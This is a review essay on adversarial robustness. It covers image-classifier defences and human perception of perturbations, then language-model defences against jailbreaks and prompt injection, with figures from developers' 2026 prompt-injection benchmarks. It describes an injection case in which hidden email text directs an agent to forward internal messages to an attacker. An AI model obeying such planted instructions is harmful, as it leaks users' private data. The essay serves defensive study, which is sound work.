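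The methods that help at 8/255 didn't reliably help here. In a separate experiment with LPIPS-based training, larger networks did worse than smaller ones. Adding a million generated images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst-case score, and longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score. MultiRobustBench accepts only deterministic models, so it can't show whether diffusion purifiers, which are promoted mainly for handling unfamiliar attacks, would do better.

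People cope well with at least some alterations far outside the usual limit. In a test reported in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs covered with geometric patterns, a type of alteration that had been especially effective against some models. They averaged over 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, though they had only ten classes to choose from.

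### Training for several kinds at once

A defender can train on more kinds of perturbation by attacking each image in several ways and using either the average loss or the largest one. A method called MSD instead combines the attacks by trying an l1, an l2 and an l-infinity step at each PGD iteration and keeping whichever raises the loss most. Other methods pick one kind of attack at random for each image, which takes less compute. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that improving robustness to one kind of attack can reduce robustness to another, and that the compute required can become a serious problem as the number of attacks grows.

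The strictest common measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a model gets right under every attack in the set. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks taken from a curve between trained networks, and chooses how to use them for each image. These are its union accuracies for l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks, next to those of MSD and another earlier method:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
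|---|---|---|
| MSD | 15.21% | 35.84% |
| ERMC | 15.86% | 37.52% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 18.23% | 39.65% |

*S2O* (2026) adds a term based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-attack method, and reports the best union accuracy yet on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. The gains are small, and the method still fails on more than four in five CIFAR-100 images.

Some reported figures look better because they average over attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) gives a "union" score of 60.68% on CIFAR-10, which is the mean of the network's 53.29% accuracy under l-infinity attacks and 68.07% under l2 attacks. True union accuracy can't exceed 53.29%, and could be as low as 21.36% if the two attacks succeeded on different images. In Talluri's tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, average robustness was 23.5 points higher than worst-case robustness.

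A defender could also retrain the model when new attacks appear, as *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes. Talluri points out that this doesn't guarantee protection against kinds of attack the training hasn't covered.

### Measuring what people see

A limit based on human perception might solve both problems, by allowing harmless shifts of colour or position and forbidding small changes that alter the subject. LPIPS, the best-known attempt, passes the original and altered images through a trained network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. Two of the three models with the highest worst-case scores in MultiRobustBench were trained on LPIPS attacks, but their accuracy on unaltered images was only about 72%.

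Distances like this are useful, but they don't establish what people notice. *RAID* (2025), a collection of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. The paper avoids calling even the smallest of these changes imperceptible. LPIPS also relies on a neural network, which an attacker can fool. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that both LPIPS and DreamSim, a newer measure that matches human judgements better, are vulnerable. These measures therefore need the same defences as the models they help to test, and researchers have trained more robust versions.

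The budget is a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is to people. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at 40 images perturbed by four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They were told, wrongly, that half the images were unaltered, and were asked to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others.

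### When perturbations mislead people

People can notice noise on a picture of a dog and still see a dog. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that perturbations could influence people's answers when they had little time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) then removed the time limit.

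In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, say of an omelette. One copy was perturbed to push networks towards "cat", and the other towards a different wrong class. People had to say which copy looked more like a cat. When pixel values changed by at most 2 out of 255, they chose the copy perturbed towards "cat" 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

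The effect on people is statistically reliable but tiny, and it was measured by making them choose between two pictures of omelettes. When people had to classify a perturbed picture instead, they made few errors even at a perturbation size of 16/255. At 32/255, with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they were wrong 13.5% of the time. They were wrong 8.9% of the time when the same perturbation was flipped upside down, which keeps its strength but removes most of its effect on networks.

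Perturbations made on adversarially trained models affect people far more than those made on ordinary models. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people perturbed photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. At an l2 budget of 30, perturbations from a robust network changed about 90% of people's answers, while those from an ordinary network had little effect. When the attack aimed at a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

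This is strong evidence that a robust model's mistakes can resemble people's, but the perturbation budget was large. On images of that size, a limit of 8/255 per value allows an l2 length of at most about 12, while a length of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20/255.

### People on the standard benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on images perturbed at 8/255. They used the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their leading model had misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the perturbed images, and the people also classified the originals.

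The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people identified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, so the attack seems to have produced an image of the wrong class. The rest were mostly too ambiguous to recognise.

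Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would get the other 7,371 images right. That is close to the ceiling their scaling formula had predicted. The agreement is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are a very small and unrepresentative sample. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, and the raters got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong, so the perturbation didn't cause every error. However, the attack targeted the model, and one that could target a person directly might lower human accuracy further.

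### Fort's two pictures

Fort makes a similar argument for the multi-resolution design. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, Fort showed the audience two altered pictures that had fooled the model within the 8/255 limit. The model had called a house a road and the sea a mountain. Given a short list of classes to choose from, the audience mostly agreed with the model. Fort concludes that some "successful" attacks have changed what the picture shows, and that benchmarks shouldn't count them as failures of the model.

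The findings of Bartoldson and colleagues make the conclusion plausible, but the demonstration adds very little support. Two pictures can't show how often this happens. Fort's note includes neither a count of the audience's answers nor a comparison with the original pictures, which the audience might also have had trouble with.

When people choose from a short list of answers, the other options on the list can affect how often they agree with a network. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argued that people can reliably anticipate a network's answers even for strange, meaningless-looking images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, repeated part of the work with different answer options. When the alternatives were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of such images. They then used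 alternatives that also fitted the image, such as a lighter or a table lamp for a glowing orange curve that a network confidently called a volcano. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Those images weren't altered photographs, so the figures don't apply directly here, but they show how much a list of options can affect the result. A better test of Fort's claim would use a random sample of successful attacks, offer all 100 classes, and show other people the originals and copies with the perturbation flipped.

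Even if some mistakes do match, a robust model may not categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four models used to make the pictures matched people about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because a person could agree with only one model in each pair. The experiment therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

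A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that hadn't been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models that were more robust didn't agree with people noticeably more often. The pictures weren't small alterations of photographs, so these results don't contradict Gaziv and colleagues, but they make it risky to assume that people would share a robust model's errors.

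### What score should a defence aim for?

If a perturbation makes a horse look like a deer, the benchmark still counts only "horse" as correct. A model could therefore get a perfect score only by ignoring changes that people rightly respond to. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies an extreme version of this failure, in which an attacker changes an image until people no longer recognise it, but the model keeps its original answer. Researchers don't yet know whether training against small perturbations reduces or worsens this failure.

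Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing images that people can't recognise after the attack. This raises their model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Of the 2,629 images that fooled the model, 1,902 (72%) were still recognisable by the researchers' rule.

For most defences, the gap is much larger. The robust CIFAR-10 models compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) kept between 27% and 64% accuracy at 8/255. Unrecognisable images probably account for fewer of their errors. Bartoldson and colleagues found their 727 images by attacking an exceptionally robust model, and experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that attacks on less robust models rarely change what people see.

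## Do the same proposals work for text?

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. Changing one letter turns "the patient is not allergic" into "the patient is now allergic", while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning.

Text also consists of separate symbols. A language model splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient can show how those numbers should change, but an attacker can only swap one token for another, and usually no token has the resulting embedding. Searching for harmful text is therefore slower and less reliable than running PGD on an image, so a failed attack is even weaker evidence that a defence works.

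Defenders face two main problems, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of near-gibberish called an adversarial suffix, which is the closest thing in text to an adversarial perturbation. In prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something the model will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives the example of an email with hidden text telling an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, a vulnerable agent also follows the hidden instruction.

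That instruction doesn't need to be disguised. If the user had typed it, the agent should probably have obeyed. Defending an image classifier means getting it to give the same answer whether or not someone has altered the picture, but a defended agent has to treat identical words differently depending on who wrote them, which cleaning the text can't reveal.

### Rewriting the prompt and voting

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried having a second model paraphrase the prompt before the main model reads it. A question about vaccines followed by twenty meaningless tokens might come back as just the question. On two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing reduced the attack's success rate to about that of the same harmful requests without the adversarial suffix. It also made the models' ordinary answers worse, so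 Jain and colleagues thought it most realistic to paraphrase only the prompts that a detector had flagged. They expected that an attacker with full access to the model could adapt to the paraphrasing.

Retokenization keeps the text but splits it into different tokens. A model that normally receives "unbelievable" as "un" and "believable" might instead receive "un", "bel", "iev" and "able". The meaning should survive, but an adversarial suffix tuned to one sequence of tokens becomes a different sequence, which can disrupt the attack much as random cropping disrupts an image perturbation.

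Robey and colleagues (2023) adapted randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies, in *SmoothLLM*. It works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly alter a share of the characters in each. With 10% altered, "What time does the pharmacy close?" might become "What tVme does the phar8acy cl%se?"
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Judge whether each answer shows a successful jailbreak, and take a majority vote.
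4. Return a random answer from the majority.

Inserting 10% more characters into an adversarial suffix, or altering 10% of its characters in a continuous stretch, reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. But the attacker had made those suffixes for an undefended model, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments with JPEG compression and cropping.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for images, which holds for any base classifier. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once enough characters change. That is reasonable for a finely tuned suffix, but a persuasive paragraph stays persuasive despite a few typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the protection against such jailbreaks as moderate, and the loss of ordinary performance as too high for the robustness gained. It proposes voting over copies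 whose wording changes but whose meaning doesn't. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings instead, which makes small changes possible again. It also notes that many rival defences use a second language model to paraphrase prompts or judge answers, and that this model may need defending too. Diffusion purifiers had the same problem with their denoising networks.

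Text does make one kind of proof easier, because a short addition can be removed by trial and error. Erase-and-Check, another method from 2023, deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request when it appears alone, and an attacker adds a suffix of up to 20 tokens. Deleting between 0 and 20 tokens from the end produces 21 versions, one of which is the original request, so the filter will flag it. The number of versions rises quickly if the additions could be anywhere. In a prompt of 100 tokens, there are 1,811 versions to check for a single block of up to 20 tokens, and more than 75 million for five scattered tokens. The proof also depends on the filter recognising the harmful request when it appears alone, so it doesn't help much when the same request would be fine coming from the user.

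### Filters for improbable text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For gibberish, with probabilities of around 1/5,000, it is 5,000. A short suffix can hide in a long prompt, since 90 ordinary tokens and 10 tokens of gibberish have a combined perplexity of only about 35. Jain and colleagues therefore had good reason to test a version of the filter that measures short windows of text separately.

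Supporters of perplexity filters argue that they raise few false alarms, because people rarely write improbable prompts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, as of late 2023, gradient-based attacks had trouble getting past either perplexity filters or paraphrasing. This was probably partly because text is hard to search, and the survey called for adaptive attacks to test such defences properly.

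An injected instruction in plain English evades a perplexity filter, because a request to forward some messages is about as probable as any other sentence in an email. The filter detects only particular attacks, like the early image detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested.

### Marking text the model shouldn't obey

Spotlighting tries to supply the missing information about where text came from. Hines and colleagues (2024) describe several versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The simplest puts special symbols before and after an untrusted document and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a symbol, so a sentence might read "The^meeting^is^on^Tuesday". Encoding changes the letters themselves, for example by moving each one 13 places along the alphabet, which turns "meeting"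 into "zrrgvat". The encoded text looks nothing like the user's instructions, but a capable model can still read it.

Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting cut the success rate of injections from over 50% to under 2% on OpenAI's GPT models, with little effect on the models' ordinary work. Spotlighting needs no training, although a weak model may struggle to read encoded text. *RAISED* (2026) trains agents to resist injections and compares this training with spotlighting and with an even simpler method that repeats the user's task after every document the agent retrieves.

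*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's test of a version of spotlighting on Gemini. The system inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, and warned the model about untrusted text. Google's researchers found that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to act on it. They expected this to work badly in some languages. The defence was therefore closer to retokenization than to a label the model understood. Similarly, DiffPure's protection came largely from randomness rather than from restoring natural images, so a low attack success rate didn't show that the explanation for either defence was right.

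### Training the model to obey one channel

*StruQ* (2024) trains a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore instructions in the document. An application sends the model a structured query, with the user's instruction in one part and the document in another, and a front end keeps the two apart. The developers start with a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. They train it on ordinary instruction data, plus examples where the document contains an extra instruction that the model should always ignore. If the user asks for a summary of a restaurant review that contains a request for a poem, the model learns to write the summary.

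*SecAlign* (2024) also shows the model the wrong answer. Each training example has an injected input, a good answer that follows the user and a bad one that follows the injection. The developers built these examples from Cleaned Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Training minimises

−log S( β · log[π(good)/π₀(good)] − β · log[π(bad)/π₀(bad)] ),

where π is the probability that the new model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, S squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, compared with the original model. StruQ rewards only the good answer, so the bad one can remain fairly likely.

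In SecAlign's tests, two attacks that automatically optimised the injected text succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against an undefended model. StruQ and SecAlign both stopped simple injections, but StruQ was still vulnerable to optimised ones. SecAlign reduced the success rate of optimised injections to less than a quarter of the rate under StruQ.

Both methods resemble adversarial training, but they train on simple injections prepared in advance instead of attacking the current model at every step. This makes them closer to the early image defences that trained against a weak attack. SecAlign's results against stronger attacks suggest that its training generalises better than those defences did, though this conclusion depends on how good the attacks were.

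Another way to mark the channel is to use separate embeddings for instructions and documents. The word "forward", which normally has the same embedding wherever it appears, would have one in an instruction and another in a document. An attacker who controls only the document then can't produce the embeddings reserved for instructions. *SecAlign* lists a method of this type, ISE, among existing defences. The model still has to learn to give the two kinds of embedding different authority, because its later layers mix information from the whole input.

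LEAF, the method in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), is closer to adversarial training for images. It fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder so that its output for a slightly misspelled text stays close to the original encoder's output for the correct text. This is FARE's objective with character edits in place of pixel changes. The new encoder classified attacked text more accurately and improved image generation and image search from altered text. LEAF doesn't cover attacks that replace whole tokens, because these often change the meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* also trained the image and text encoders separately, so an attack on both at once might still work. LEAF defends against misspellings chosen by an attacker, and has little to do with instructions in documents.

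### Attackers who know the defence

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a weakness in the original tests of StruQ and SecAlign. The reported attack success rates were close to zero for simple injections, and an optimised attack succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign. But those figures came mainly from a single injected instruction, which asked the model to print a particular phrase. With a wider set of tasks and injections, the results for the optimised attack were very different. The paper also presents adaptive attacks against both defences.

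Testing a text defence against only one inserted phrase, or one type of request, is like testing an image defence against one target class. The model might learn to ignore that phrase or type of request without learning to ignore instructions in documents generally.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, broke twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them with success rates above 90%.

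A defence that has been tested only against fixed attacks therefore deserves as much suspicion in text as it does in images. Supporters of filters and other added safeguards can reply that a system may be secure enough in practice even if the model inside it is not. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* recounts that the programmer Simon Willison rejected this view in 2022, arguing that a determined attacker should be able to get around a defence that relies on complexity. Developers can measure how much effort that takes, and some now publish figures.

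### What developers reported in 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. A paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States, describes one on prompt injection. Gray Swan also built a benchmark from such attacks. Its 37 scenarios cover coding, using software tools and controlling a computer screen, and it includes 1,804 attacks that worked on many models.

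The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on this benchmark, with 15 attempts allowed, succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1, released later, as its most robust model yet on the benchmark.

These are good results, but the attacks are fixed, so the results measure how well existing attacks transfer to a new model rather than how well it resists an attacker who adapts to it. Anthropic notes that models used in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because people tailored many of the attacks to them. A newer model can therefore score better even if it is no harder to attack directly. Comparing developers is even harder, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard filters but without its special safeguards against injection, while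 other companies' public systems may have included extra protection.

Anthropic has also used adaptive attacks. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites an attack success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk this implies depends on whether the percentage counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If only 0.41% of scenarios had any success in 200 attempts, the model would be far safer.

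Results for an older model show that real attempts aren't independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some scenarios therefore seem much harder to break than others, but the single-attempt figure is still a poor guide to what a patient attacker can do. Opus 5's score after 15 attempts suggests a large improvement since then, though the tests may differ too much for a direct comparison.

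Attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios that tested it as a browser agent with Anthropic's own software. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, and the result means much more if the attacker could adapt and try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that attacks had hijacked an Anthropic browser agent 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged, so Opus 5's result may be partly due to safeguards in the software rather than the model itself.

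A low attack success rate can still leave many people exposed, because they use the same model. Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since one email that works can go to a thousand inboxes. An image that fools one classifier can be reused in the same way, but an agent with access to private messages can do more damage than a wrong label.

### Stopping the action

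An agent that is fooled by an injected instruction usually has to act on it before anyone is harmed, for example by sending a message or deleting a file, and another part of the system can block that action. Defenders of image classifiers lack this option because the wrong answer is itself the harm, as when a classifier calls a dog a cat.

Anthropic uses both kinds of check in Claude Code, its programming agent. One scans tool results for injected instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic says that an attack would have to defeat the two independently. If each stopped 95% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only 0.25% would get through both. If the same attacks tended to fool both, the figure could be as high as 5%. Bryniarski and colleagues showed that a single perturbation to an image can fool both a classifier and a detector, so the claim of independence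 should be tested with attacks aimed at the whole system.

The check on actions has an advantage, though, because it doesn't have to recognise the injection. Sending a month of private messages to a stranger is suspicious however the request in the email was worded. The check helps less when the damage is in the answer itself, for example when an agent recommends a bad product because of an instruction on the seller's page.
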